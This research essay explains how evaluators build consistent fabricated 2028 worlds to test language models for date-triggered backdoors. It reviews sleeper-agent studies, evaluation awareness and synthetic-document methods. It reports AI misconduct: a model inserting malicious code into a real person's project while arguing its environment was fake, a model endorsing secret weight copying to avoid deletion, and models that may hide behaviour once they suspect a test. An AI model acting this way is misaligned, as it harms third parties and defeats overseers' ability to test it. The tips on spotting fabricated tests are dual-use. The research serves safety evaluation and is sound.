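# Keeping a fabricated future world consistent across many documents and tools

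## What a fabricated future has to keep consistent

A fabricated future is invented material, dated later than anything in a language model's training data, that an evaluator presents to the model as real. It can include news stories, prices, people, emails, files and software. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so reading about later events gives it evidence that time has passed since its training. Some AI systems might behave differently once such evidence accumulates, and an evaluator who wants to find out before the real date arrives has to fabricate the evidence.

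### Why an evaluator would want one

The theory goes back at least to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which describes a system that behaves well in training only because its developers would otherwise modify it. Such a system must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the system itself does. The paper stresses that the system only has to expect this, so one that wrongly thinks it has a chance to defect may still be deceptive in this way. If a model behaves well only until it infers that a couple of years have passed, a test that persuades it in 2026 that the year is 2028 might therefore bring out the later behaviour early.

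Researchers can train a model to change its behaviour based on the date. A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act aligned in training and misaligned in deployment, with a different calendar date as the sign of deployment. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived safety training. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) used a simpler trigger. Its training examples were pairs of one-line database tasks that differed only in the year. "Year: 2025" was followed by an ordinary query, and "Year: 2026" by the same query plus a command that deletes the table.

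An evaluator could expose a model like that by changing one digit. A model that worked out the date from its surroundings would be harder to fool. Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models whose hidden behaviour starts when they read news headlines from after the cutoff. In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately put the trigger in, and no experiment shows a model developing one unaided. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no sabotage of safety research in four models, but warn that a model inclined to sabotage might act only on a trigger that their scenarios did not contain.

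### How the material reaches the model

The model under test, called the target model, starts with a system prompt, which is the set of instructions and background that comes before the user's first message. Each time the target runs a search, opens a file or calls a program, it receives text called a tool reply. In a test, the evaluator writes these replies or has software write them. Information about the invented 2028 therefore reaches the target through several separate channels, any of which could contradict the others.

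The danger is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In the scenarios that Souly and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. An evaluator learns very little when a suspicious model behaves well, because the model may have no date-dependent behaviour, or it may have spotted the test and held back.

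Souly and colleagues also distinguish suspicion caused by the task, such as an unusually high-stakes request, from suspicion caused by the environment, such as tool replies that look wrong. Task-driven suspicion does less harm than it seems to if the model will meet the same tasks in deployment, because it would be just as suspicious there. This reasoning doesn't apply to environment-driven suspicion. A fabricated future adds many environmental details that could make the model suspicious, even when the task is as routine as payroll.

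### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose that in the invented world it is March 2028 and a firm is changing its payroll software. The new version came out on Monday 14 February 2028, and the price rose 12%, from $50 to $56. The target model must help with the changeover and can search the web, read staff email and open files. The material must be consistent within each document, across documents and tools, with real facts from before the cutoff, and with the technical setting. Local consistency means that the facts within one document, or about one event, agree. Global consistency extends this to all the events, documents and tools, and is much harder to achieve.

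**Within one document.** An email from 2028 is dated "Tuesday 14 February", but that day is a Monday in 2028, and the target needs only a calendar to spot the error. A person or a model drafting the email could easily make this mistake by copying an older one, since 14 February was a Tuesday in 2023. The year 2028 is also a leap year, so a February payslip that counts 28 days would be off by one.

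A fabricated world's documents and tool replies have to agree with one another. For example, a supplier's announcement might give the new price as $56 while an invoice in the accounts folder is for $55. The target can notice the conflict only after reading both, perhaps forty steps apart, one through a search and the other through a file reader. An evaluator can reduce this risk by generating every document and tool reply from the world state, a single stored record of what is true in the invented world.

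Automatic checks also help, within limits. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes training exercises for security analysts in which all the documents are drawn from one structured description of an invented incident. The researchers planted four errors, including an event placed before the one it should follow and an altered machine address in an alert. Their checker caught all four and flagged nothing in the clean version. That is a small test, though, and the checker covers only structured fields. When the language model GLM-5.3 wrote seven alert descriptions, the checker could not tell whether the incident description supported every sentence in them. A similar program would catch the $55 in the invoice's total but miss an email that calls the increase "about a tenth".

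A fabricated future must agree with real facts from before the target's training cutoff. These include settled history and events already scheduled by then, such as elections, sporting events and the expiry of laws. For example, a business report dated March 2028 contradicts them if it says the Los Angeles Olympics are over, because the Games open in July 2028 and a recent model will have read that many times. The evaluator cannot change these facts, because the target learned them in training. *Deluding AIs*, a talk by the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes the same difficulty for falsehoods that a developer plants in training data. The rest of the data still contains evidence against the falsehood, and the model may notice the conflict.

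Real facts are also connected to one another. In *If this were a test, how much would it cost?*, Vojta Kovařík gives the example of an evaluator who filters a model's web traffic and replaces every mention of the true date with a false one. The model could still detect that it is supposedly summer while online shops are advertising Christmas goods.

A fabricated future also has to be consistent with the technical setting. The test runs on a real computer in 2026, and its files and software can reveal the real date. Notes about the February 2028 release may be in a file with a 2026 timestamp because the evaluator saved it then. The operating system may report a version that would be two years out of date by 2028. Many chat templates, the code that formats a conversation for the model, also insert today's date automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set*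 that none of eleven widely used evaluation packages fixes that date by default.

Even if a clock shows the right year, the way it advances can reveal that the world is simulated. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a category for agents that treated their surroundings as simulated without suspecting an evaluation. Most of these agents had noticed that the clock advanced with each tool call, whereas a clock in a real office also advances while nobody is doing anything.

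The damage each of these slips would do depends on how much more often it turns up in tests than in ordinary office files. People get weekdays wrong, suppliers send wrong invoices or give discounts, and a machine with a bad clock can give a file a strange timestamp. The Olympics report is by far the worst of the four, because it is hard to think of an honest way for it to exist in March 2028.

### How errors add up

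Any one of these mistakes is easy to avoid, but avoiding all of them in a large set of documents is much harder. Suppose a set has 30 documents with 10 facts in each, for a total of 300 mentions, and each mention independently has a chance *p* of being wrong. The chance that the whole set is free of errors is then (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, and the average set contains three errors. If *p* is 0.1%, it is about 74%. To have a 95% chance of an error-free set, the evaluator would need an error rate of roughly one in 5,800 mentions.

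Thirty documents is not many for a model that can search the web. Vojta's essay compares the evaluator's job to writing fiction, where each new detail can clash with every existing one, so possible conflicts grow faster than the number of details. Among 300 mentions there are 44,850 pairs. Most of those pairs are unrelated (a weekday cannot contradict a price), but the evaluator has to know which ones are related, and the target needs to find only a few that clash.

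This calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, and they probably aren't, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose a writer who misreads the brief gets all ten facts in a document wrong together. At the same average error rate of 1%, there are then 30 chances to fail instead of 300, and the chance of a clean set rises to 74%. If the error is in the source, such as a price stored as $55 by mistake, every document repeats it and they all agree with each other.

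The target will also miss some errors. If it notices only one in five, then at the 1% error rate it has about a 55% chance of getting through all 300 mentions without noticing any. The one-in-five figure is a guess about current models. Better models will catch more, so the same documents will be less convincing to them.

An audit of a real benchmark suggests that 1% may be too low a guess for the error rate. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw. Each task includes a description, a patch and versions of the program from before and after the fix. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 of the tasks, or 22.4%. If each task rested on ten independent facts, the error rate would be about 2.5% per fact. The errors also clustered, with the description and the patch both at fault in 110 tasks, a category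 called "joint mismatch".

These materials come from real software projects, so the audit also shows that genuine records contradict each other fairly often. A target that took every mismatch as proof of a test would often be wrong.

Even a fully consistent world may not convince a model. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a project belonging to a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation and asked the model whether that person was real. In 12% of its answers, it cited 2026 dates on the system clock or security certificates as a sign that everything was simulated, although the year really was 2026. In about 1%, it cited the fact that independent sources agreed on the date, arguing that a good simulation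 would have a coherent, time-shifted internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this is backwards, since a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. They also suspect motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a model with nothing at stake would interpret dates, but they do show that getting every date right can fail to convince a model that its environment is real.

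### The nearest thing to a complete test

Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no published test that builds a whole fabricated future to look for date-dependent behaviour. Researchers have built large parts of one for other reasons. For example, *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) invents news to study how models take in new facts.

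The closest match is a small project, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, whose author invented a single fact about 2027, that a research body called the Machine Cognition Consortium concludes that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons. The author generated 6,903 documents from a one-page description of that finding, trained Qwen3-32B on them, and checked its behaviour. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, and in one run it endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In most other scenarios it behaved much like the untrained version. The project studied the effect of a new belief, so it is weak evidence about dates. The author noticed, though, that the model seldom brought up the finding without a cue, such as being told that the year was 2027.

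The fabricated world was inconsistent even with only one invented fact. Another language model played the interviewer and had not been told the story, so it kept insisting that the Consortium did not exist. Under that pressure, the trained model alternated between admitting that it had made the institution up and defending its existence. Another scenario put the real current date in the system prompt, which the author concedes may have kept the model from using a fact about 2027.

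## News headlines from after the cutoff as a sign of the future

The simplest way to tell a model that time has passed is to write the year in its prompt. Hubinger and colleagues used a stated year as the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). This kind of trigger requires no invented news and little sense of time from the model. Any other short phrase would probably have worked too.

### Headlines as the trigger

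In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used headlines as triggers, so the model had to infer the date. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. Anyone planting one wants it to stay dormant during training and testing. The data for those stages mostly describes events that have already happened, so later headlines would reach the model only once people were using it.

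News headlines can show a model that its cutoff has passed only if it can tell later events from earlier ones. The researchers tested this with prompts and with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The probes distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. If they were equally accurate on both, one "future" classification would multiply the odds that the cutoff had passed by nine, and three independent ones would multiply them by 729. A page of news should therefore be much stronger evidence than a single headline, although five reports of the same story are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

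A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it. Price and colleagues came closer to showing that in another experiment, where they found a steering vector for the date, a pattern they could add to the activations to shift the model's internal representation of when it is. Adding it changed how often the backdoor fired. An evaluator with access to a model's weights could try this instead of fabricating documents, but it would be hard to know whether the vector captured everything a model picks up from two years of real change.

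These backdoors were also fairly easy to remove. Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well on them but poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Price and colleagues took this as initial evidence that standard safety measures are enough for models of modest size. I would not extend that conclusion to the much larger models of 2026, or to a model that developed such behaviour without being trained to.

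### Unfamiliar news and future news

A headline from after the cutoff is also one the model has never seen, so a trigger could depend on the headline's date or on its unfamiliarity. *Dated Data* (2024) tested models whose web data ended in early 2020 and found that they predicted New York Times articles less well from about that point on. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that activations also reflect when a model learned something. After six rounds of training in sequence, probes could distinguish names from the earliest and latest rounds with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probes had not been trained on. A probe that seems to separate past headlines from future ones may therefore be detecting how familiar they are to the model.

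This would be partly good news for an evaluator, since an invented story about 2028 is at least as unfamiliar as a real one. But a story about a forgotten council meeting from 2015 is just as unfamiliar, so a sensible control would be to show the target obscure real headlines from well before its cutoff. If the hidden behaviour appears there too, the model is reacting to unfamiliar text, and the test does not show whether it also responds to dates.

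The evaluator also has to know when a given model's knowledge ends, which is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models questions about news events with known dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the provider gave a cutoff of January 2025, and the model's own answer was April 2024. The benchmark found two boundaries, the later one in December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff. In that case, the model already knows the headlines from just after that date, and a backdoor like the one above might not activate.

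A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its developer states a cutoff of December 2023. The model may well be able to recall major news from 2022 but not a share's closing price from March of that year. Because the boundary depends on the kind of fact, the evaluator should check it with material like that in the test.

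### What real news supplies

Real headlines are consistent with one another without any work by the evaluator. If rain stopped a cricket match, the match report and the weather page agree because both describe the same afternoon. Real news also fits what the model learned before its cutoff. Elections happen when the law requires them, and the new finance minister is a person who existed before the cutoff. An evaluator inventing 300 facts would have to arrange all of this by hand. Newspapers also make mistakes, but these are realistic because they come from real reporting.

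Using real headlines still takes some work. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) built archives of real news to study whether a planted article can mislead AI forecasting systems. Each archive covered the two weeks up to a chosen date, and they had to remove passages that revealed later events. They also asked every model, without search, about 20 dated events from 2026, and went ahead only because every model answered "unknown" to all of them. An evaluator using real headlines to signal the future could copy both steps, but would still need to make the dates in the emails, files and system clock match the headlines.

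Real news can only cover events that have already happened. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, about four months after its stated cutoff, so an evaluator testing it on release day had roughly four months of post-cutoff news to show it. More news accumulates over time, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know today how a new model will behave in 2028. Replaying real conversations has the same advantage and the same limit.

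Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using old models. Some Llama 3 models have a stated cutoff of December 2023, and an evaluator could now show them three years of real news from after that date without making anything up. That would be a good way to develop the method and to learn whether headlines alone affect a model that nobody has trained to react to them. But it would not test the newer models that people worry about.

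### Invented stories next to real ones

For dates after today, the evaluator has to invent the news, and models may detect that it is fabricated. Zhang and Stadie's study provides the best available measurement of this, though it was not about date-dependent behaviour. They used 195 sets of five passages, each set mixing one invented article with genuine recent news. They showed four models each passage separately, along with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

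Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every invented passage but also 68% of the real ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of the invented passages and 20% of the real ones. Across the models, a flag only about doubles the odds that a passage is invented. The models could not check events after their cutoff, and real news can look just as implausible as invented news. Gemini 3 has rejected true documents for much the same reason.

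The models could tell invented articles from real ones when they had both to compare. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was invented, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The invented articles may have stood out because each was written to push a forecast in a particular direction, so duller ones might be harder to spot.

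One tempting shortcut is to take a real archive and add a few invented stories to carry the date forward. This lets the target compare the invented stories with real ones, which worked so well here. If the 2028 world is wholly invented, the target has no real 2028 articles to compare with, but it can still compare the style with everything it read in training.

The models rarely raised the matter unprompted. When their actual task was forecasting, the written reasons for their forecasts questioned the invented event in only 4–6% of cases. An evaluator who asks a model whether its news is real will therefore hear far more doubt than the model would otherwise express. (It may also have doubts that it doesn't write down.)

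### What a stated date changes

A simpler approach would be to tell the model that it is 2028. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether this works. The researchers measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. The first is to ask it, using ten prompts such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. The second uses verb tense. The researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there", and if "was" is a likelier next word than "is" or "will", the model is treating 1960 as past. They repeat this for a range of years, and the year implied by verb tense is the first one for which present and future forms are likelier than past forms.

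The tense year forms during pre-training, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, and it stays close to the date when that text ends. Across 13 models, it differed from the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. The stated year settles only later, when developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, and it follows the years in those examples.

The researchers then put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for each of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In the best-known result, the stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time and the tense year only 1.7%. Both figures belong to one small model, a version of OLMo2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. (The paper's comparison across models gives 94.0% and 2.0% for it.) Other models vary a great deal:

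| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 51.3% | 1.1% |
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a year in the prompt | 94.0% | 2.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% should also be interpreted with care, because most of the target years were absurd. The small model's tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets. An evaluator is more likely to want 2028 than 2223. Of the eight targets the paper lists individually, 2029 is the closest to 2028, and the tense year for that target was 2029. For the 2041 target, it was 2024.

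Even the match for 2029 was superficial. The researchers also scored how well the balance of tenses fitted the target across every year from 1900 to 2250 (lower is better). The model scored 0.91, worse than the score of about 0.69 from giving past and future equal odds for every year (assuming natural logarithms).

They also tried naming an event instead of a year, which is closer to how headlines are written. Given the opening "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", the OLMo2 models still preferred the past tense, although those Games are in 2028. I suspect this reflects how people write about the Olympics more than what the models believe. The paper notes that this kind of test can't cover the far future, because the facts needed to build it don't exist.

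Which verb a model prefers matters to an evaluator only if the hidden behaviour depends on the same thing as that preference, and nobody knows what the behaviour would depend on. A date line would probably fool a model that checks the year before misbehaving, but it might not fool one whose behaviour grew out of a vaguer sense that the world has changed. The steering result from Price and colleagues suggests that an internal representation of the date can matter, but no experiment has shown whether what matters is the year the model states, the year implied by its choice of tense, or something else.

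### Saying the date and acting on it

A study of Vietnamese geography better shows how stating the date affects ordinary answers. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) identified 20 models that knew about the reform and asked them which province various old addresses are in. With a plain system prompt and no step-by-step reasoning, the models mostly gave the old province. Adding today's date to the system prompt changed little, and 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers.

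The same information worked better inside the question. When reasoning was on and the question began with "as of" the current month, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Without reasoning, 69–99% of answers were out of date when the date was in an earlier turn or a tool reply. These follow-up tests used 80 addresses with a single run each, so the percentages are rough.

These models had already learned the facts they needed, whereas no model has learned the facts of a fabricated 2028. A date in the system prompt often failed to bring out even knowledge that the model already had, so I wouldn't expect it to do much to convince a model that two unknown years have passed. An evaluator would do better to make the date matter to the task, for example by asking which payroll rules apply in March 2028.

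A model can also go along with a date without being much affected by it. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was some past date and to answer as it would have then. GPT-5 then claimed to already know the outcome on 1% of questions, down from 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It still used what it knew but stopped saying so. Similarly, a model that agrees it is 2028 may only be following instructions.

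### Telling a trigger from noise

If a model behaves differently when the same test is dated 2028 instead of 2026, that is weak evidence of a hidden behaviour, because almost any change of date affects the model's behaviour in some way. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under every date in 2024 on tasks where the date is irrelevant. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 14 points in mathematics. No date was reliably good or bad, and scores showed no consistent trend over the year.

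Much of this effect doesn't show up in average scores. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two plausible dates typically turned 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but changed overall accuracy by only about two points. Safety tests often look for a few rare bad actions, so a few changed answers could easily be mistaken for the effect of a trigger.

The remedy is to use many dates on each side of the cutoff. Random variation should look much the same on both sides, whereas a real trigger should produce a step at or after the cutoff. The evaluator should also read the answers, because a strange date can itself affect the results. Two Llama models lost a lot of accuracy under certain dates far from the cutoff printed in their template, mostly because they refused to answer. Their responses often questioned the date, and one gave December 2023 as the end of the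 model's knowledge and 3846 as the current year. The year alone did not cause the losses, since with the day held at 14 July, no year lowered the larger model's accuracy by more than 5.2 points on either of the tests where it had lost most.

With some commercial models, the evaluator doesn't fully control the date in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, and the model could still give the current date because the provider adds a hidden date on its own servers. An evaluator who writes "March 2028" above a test of such a model may be giving it an invented date alongside the real one.

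## Document sets written from one description of an invented world

A line in the prompt can give a model the date, but a convincing simulation of 2028 also needs news stories, emails and invoices that are consistent with one another. The best-documented way to write them comes from synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on thousands of invented documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Afterwards, the model usually behaves as if it believed the claim, and this research uses "belief" only in that sense. The project about the Machine Cognition Consortium used this technique.

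An evaluator could train the target model on such documents, or leave it unchanged and put the documents in search results and files that it will find. Nearly all the published evidence concerns training, and some of it doesn't apply to documents that a model reads during a test.

### From one description to thousands of documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which starts with a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the payroll example, this would include the release date, the old and new prices, and the reasons for the increase. The reasons matter because a false claim affects other facts about the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of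 the square. If the description doesn't state whether that changes the length of a year, the documents may contradict each other about it.

A language model then condenses the universe context into key facts, such as "the new price is $56". Stating the exact price makes it less likely that a later document will give $55, calculated from "about a tenth". It also gives a checker an exact figure to look for.

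For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, then turns each type into specific ideas. For example, "invoice" might become the March 2028 invoice to a dental practice. These two steps mainly keep the documents from being too similar. An evaluator can also prevent contradictions by giving every idea an author and a date, so that an email from 10 February describes the release as still to come.

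Next, the model writes several drafts of each idea. The drafting prompt needs to include the universe context. A bug in Wang and colleagues' code left it out, which made some drafts inconsistent. In the final step, a model criticises and rewrites each draft for realism and consistency. This step at first seemed to increase belief substantially, but its benefit was more modest once Wang and colleagues fixed the bug in June 2025, because revision had mostly been correcting errors caused by the missing context. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or made things slightly worse.

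*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a more recent version of the recipe. For each fact, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a universe context of five to eight paragraphs, six to ten key facts and a list of 18 document types. Claude Sonnet 5 then combines the types with six registers, three lengths and four stances towards the fact (stating it, assuming it, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it). This gives 1,296 possible combinations for about 500 documents, so each document can have a different one.

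An editing pass then removes placeholders, hedging, comments about the writing task and any allusion to the true fact. For example, a model that knows Canada's real capital might write that people once thought the capital was Ottawa. In a fabricated 2028, the equivalent mistake would be a sentence that treats 2026 as the present.

None of these steps systematically compares the documents with the real world. Sutradhar and Roger print part of a document about an invented discovery that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished. It dates the discovery to 11 December 2026, during the Juno spacecraft's 67th close pass, but the real 67th pass took place in November 2024. This did no harm in their study. In a test, though, every document could repeat the same wrong date, and a target with information about Juno's schedule could still detect the error.

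A universe context is ordinary prose, unlike the structured fact graph behind ParallelEvents, an invented record of events from 2030 to 2035. Checking documents against a universe context therefore takes another language model, which can also make mistakes.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe 24 invented facts, using Llama 3.3 70B for most experiments. Nine of the facts were egregiously false, such as a cubic law of gravity. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air. Five were false versions of events from before the model's training cutoff, and five were about events after it, such as a failed uprising against the Syrian president in December 2024.

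To supply each fact through a prompt, the researchers had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then kept the one that worked best. To supply it through training, they used 40,000 invented documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the model's weights directly, which worked poorly throughout.

The tests of generality used tasks where the false fact matters only indirectly. For example, researchers gave a model the false fact that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and trained models both used the false facts, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false.

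When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregious. The researchers warned the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in text that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. In one example, both kinds of model initially said that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment on abortion, which voters actually rejected. After the warning, the prompted model said that the amendment had failed and gave its correct name, while the trained model repeated the invented result of 52% to 48%.

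Longer reasoning made little difference to trained-in beliefs. Qwen3-32B, tested with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. But beliefs could depend on how the researchers asked. A model trained on the cubic law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when shown the true and false descriptions side by side.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internals with truth probes. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most prompted and trained-in falsehoods as true. The researchers then trained 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not trained into it, and built probes specifically to separate the false facts from the rest. Each probe learned from 59 of the facts and classified the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of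 those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated just before it.

False events dated near or after a model's training cutoff are hard to detect because the training data contains little or nothing that contradicts them. One of the five after-cutoff "false" facts on the paper's list, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, actually happened. Training data that ended earlier could not show whether it was true.

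This is encouraging for anyone inventing plausible events in 2028, but it applies to facts that researchers have trained into a model. Facts about events after the model's training cutoff did worse when they were supplied in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, and measured how often it acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, that rate rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. On every harder test, after-cutoff facts did worse in the prompt than with ordinary document training, because the model attributed them to its context.

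Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure, but an evaluator using a fabricated future need not. If you asked someone in March 2028 about the new payroll price, they would also say that it came from the supplier's email. The evaluator needs to know whether the target thinks the email is genuine, which this measure doesn't capture.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the universe context had the weakest effect when given in the system prompt and the strongest when given in results from a web-search tool. Even untrained models often answered in line with search results that contradicted their prior knowledge. An evaluator should therefore put the news of 2028 in search results rather than rely on a briefing in the system prompt. However, the experiment graded only the models' answers, so some models may have repeated the results while doubting them.

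### Whether to train the target

Trained-in facts hold up better, but one objection to training the target on the whole invented 2028 is that the evaluator would then be testing a different model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used synthetic document finetuning heavily in 2026 and found that trained models lost some general ability. Some also failed to end their answers properly. With gpt-oss-120b, between 2% and 10% of responses trailed off into gibberish or text resembling a web page.

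A more specific problem is that training moves the model's cutoff. Once a model has learned the news of 2028, that news no longer comes from after its training, so the backdoors that Price and colleagues built might stay dormant. Slocum and colleagues report a sign of this shift in how models answered questions about events after the original cutoff. The original model declined about half the time because the events were too recent, while trained models did so only about 20% of the time.

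Nobody has tested how this kind of training affects date-dependent behaviour. It might bring out behaviour that depends on the model's general sense of the year and suppress behaviour that depends on unfamiliar news. Having the model read the documents during the test leaves its weights unchanged and is closer to how a released model would learn about 2028, so it seems the better default.

### Agreement and realism

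Slocum and colleagues compared the effects of consistency and realism. They started with deliberately poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, stated the fact vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents with different priorities. Removing the contradictions or stating the fact more directly increased belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

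Other changes to the documents' credibility had surprisingly little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference. Labelling each document at the top as synthetic and inserted to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the egregious facts. Models recognised the labelled documents as false when asked, but training on them still changed what the models believed.

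Realism may still matter in a test, even though a model in training adjusts to each document whether or not it looks real. A target that reads an unrealistic document in a staff folder can conclude that the whole situation is a test and behave accordingly.

The same paper suggests that the documents would be easy to recognise as synthetic. The original Llama model rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as those with a warning label. Revision didn't solve this, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the documents as more likely to be synthetic afterwards. These models were asked directly, whereas Zhang and Stadie's models seldom raised such doubts unprompted. Still, a document clearly doesn't look authentic just because it agrees with the universe context.

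Stating an invented fact clearly in every document helps to train a belief, but it can make a test look unrealistic. Thirty emails that all mention a 12% price rise would look odd in an office where people also write about holidays and broken printers. A test needs documents that mention the invented events only in passing, and many that don't mention them at all.

### The problem of Sarah Chen

At one point, Apollo's researchers found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents. Language models return to favourite names and phrases when they write many documents from similar prompts. (The same surname turns up in a universe context printed by Slocum and colleagues, where a Dr James Chen of Stanford scans the brains of traders.)

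A supplier's spokesperson, a tax official and a journalist could all be called Sarah Chen, and a program looking for conflicting facts would find none, but the coincidence is very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a generated document gives this name to a minor character one time in 50, and a real document one time in 10,000. One appearance then multiplies the odds that the material is generated by 200. Two appearances in unrelated documents, if independent, multiply them by 40,000. One employee's name on many emails is not evidence of this kind, because real offices also have employees who sign many emails.

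Repetition is therefore a different kind of mistake from a wrong price. No single document is wrong, but the collection as a whole doesn't look real to the target. The evidence that it is fabricated gets stronger as the evaluator adds documents, even if every new one is correct.

Names are the most visible case, but Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in their documents than in ordinary web text, probably because the documents kept presenting the false fact as unexpected. As a result, a model trained on them would often reveal the implanted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. Documents from a fabricated 2028 would have much the same flaw if they called every price change "unexpected".

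Apollo dealt with the repeated names partly by adding an "anti-universe" to the prompt, a list of names, phrases and other things to keep out of the invented world. Such a list can only include habits that somebody has noticed. Apollo also put randomly generated names into the prompts, which worked well.

Random names can cause contradictions if the evaluator draws them separately for every document. The payroll supplier's account manager might then have a different name on each invoice. It would be safer to choose the names of recurring people once, record them in the universe context, and draw new names only for people who appear in a single document.

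Apollo also has a language model grade the finished documents and discard those that break fixed requirements. The grader can check that a document represents a concept correctly and doesn't imply anything unwanted about how the target should behave. The second check is especially important in a test of behaviour. If an invented article from 2028 reports that AI systems now routinely ignore their instructions, a target that ignores its own instructions may be following the article.

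Automatic grading is hard to avoid because documents are so cheap to generate in bulk. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of 40,000 documents at about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody is going to read them all. Apollo advises starting with about five, reading them closely, correcting the description and the prompts, and repeating until the results are good. An error found at that stage takes one edit to fix, whereas later it may be in thousands of documents.

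### Making events that are new but believable

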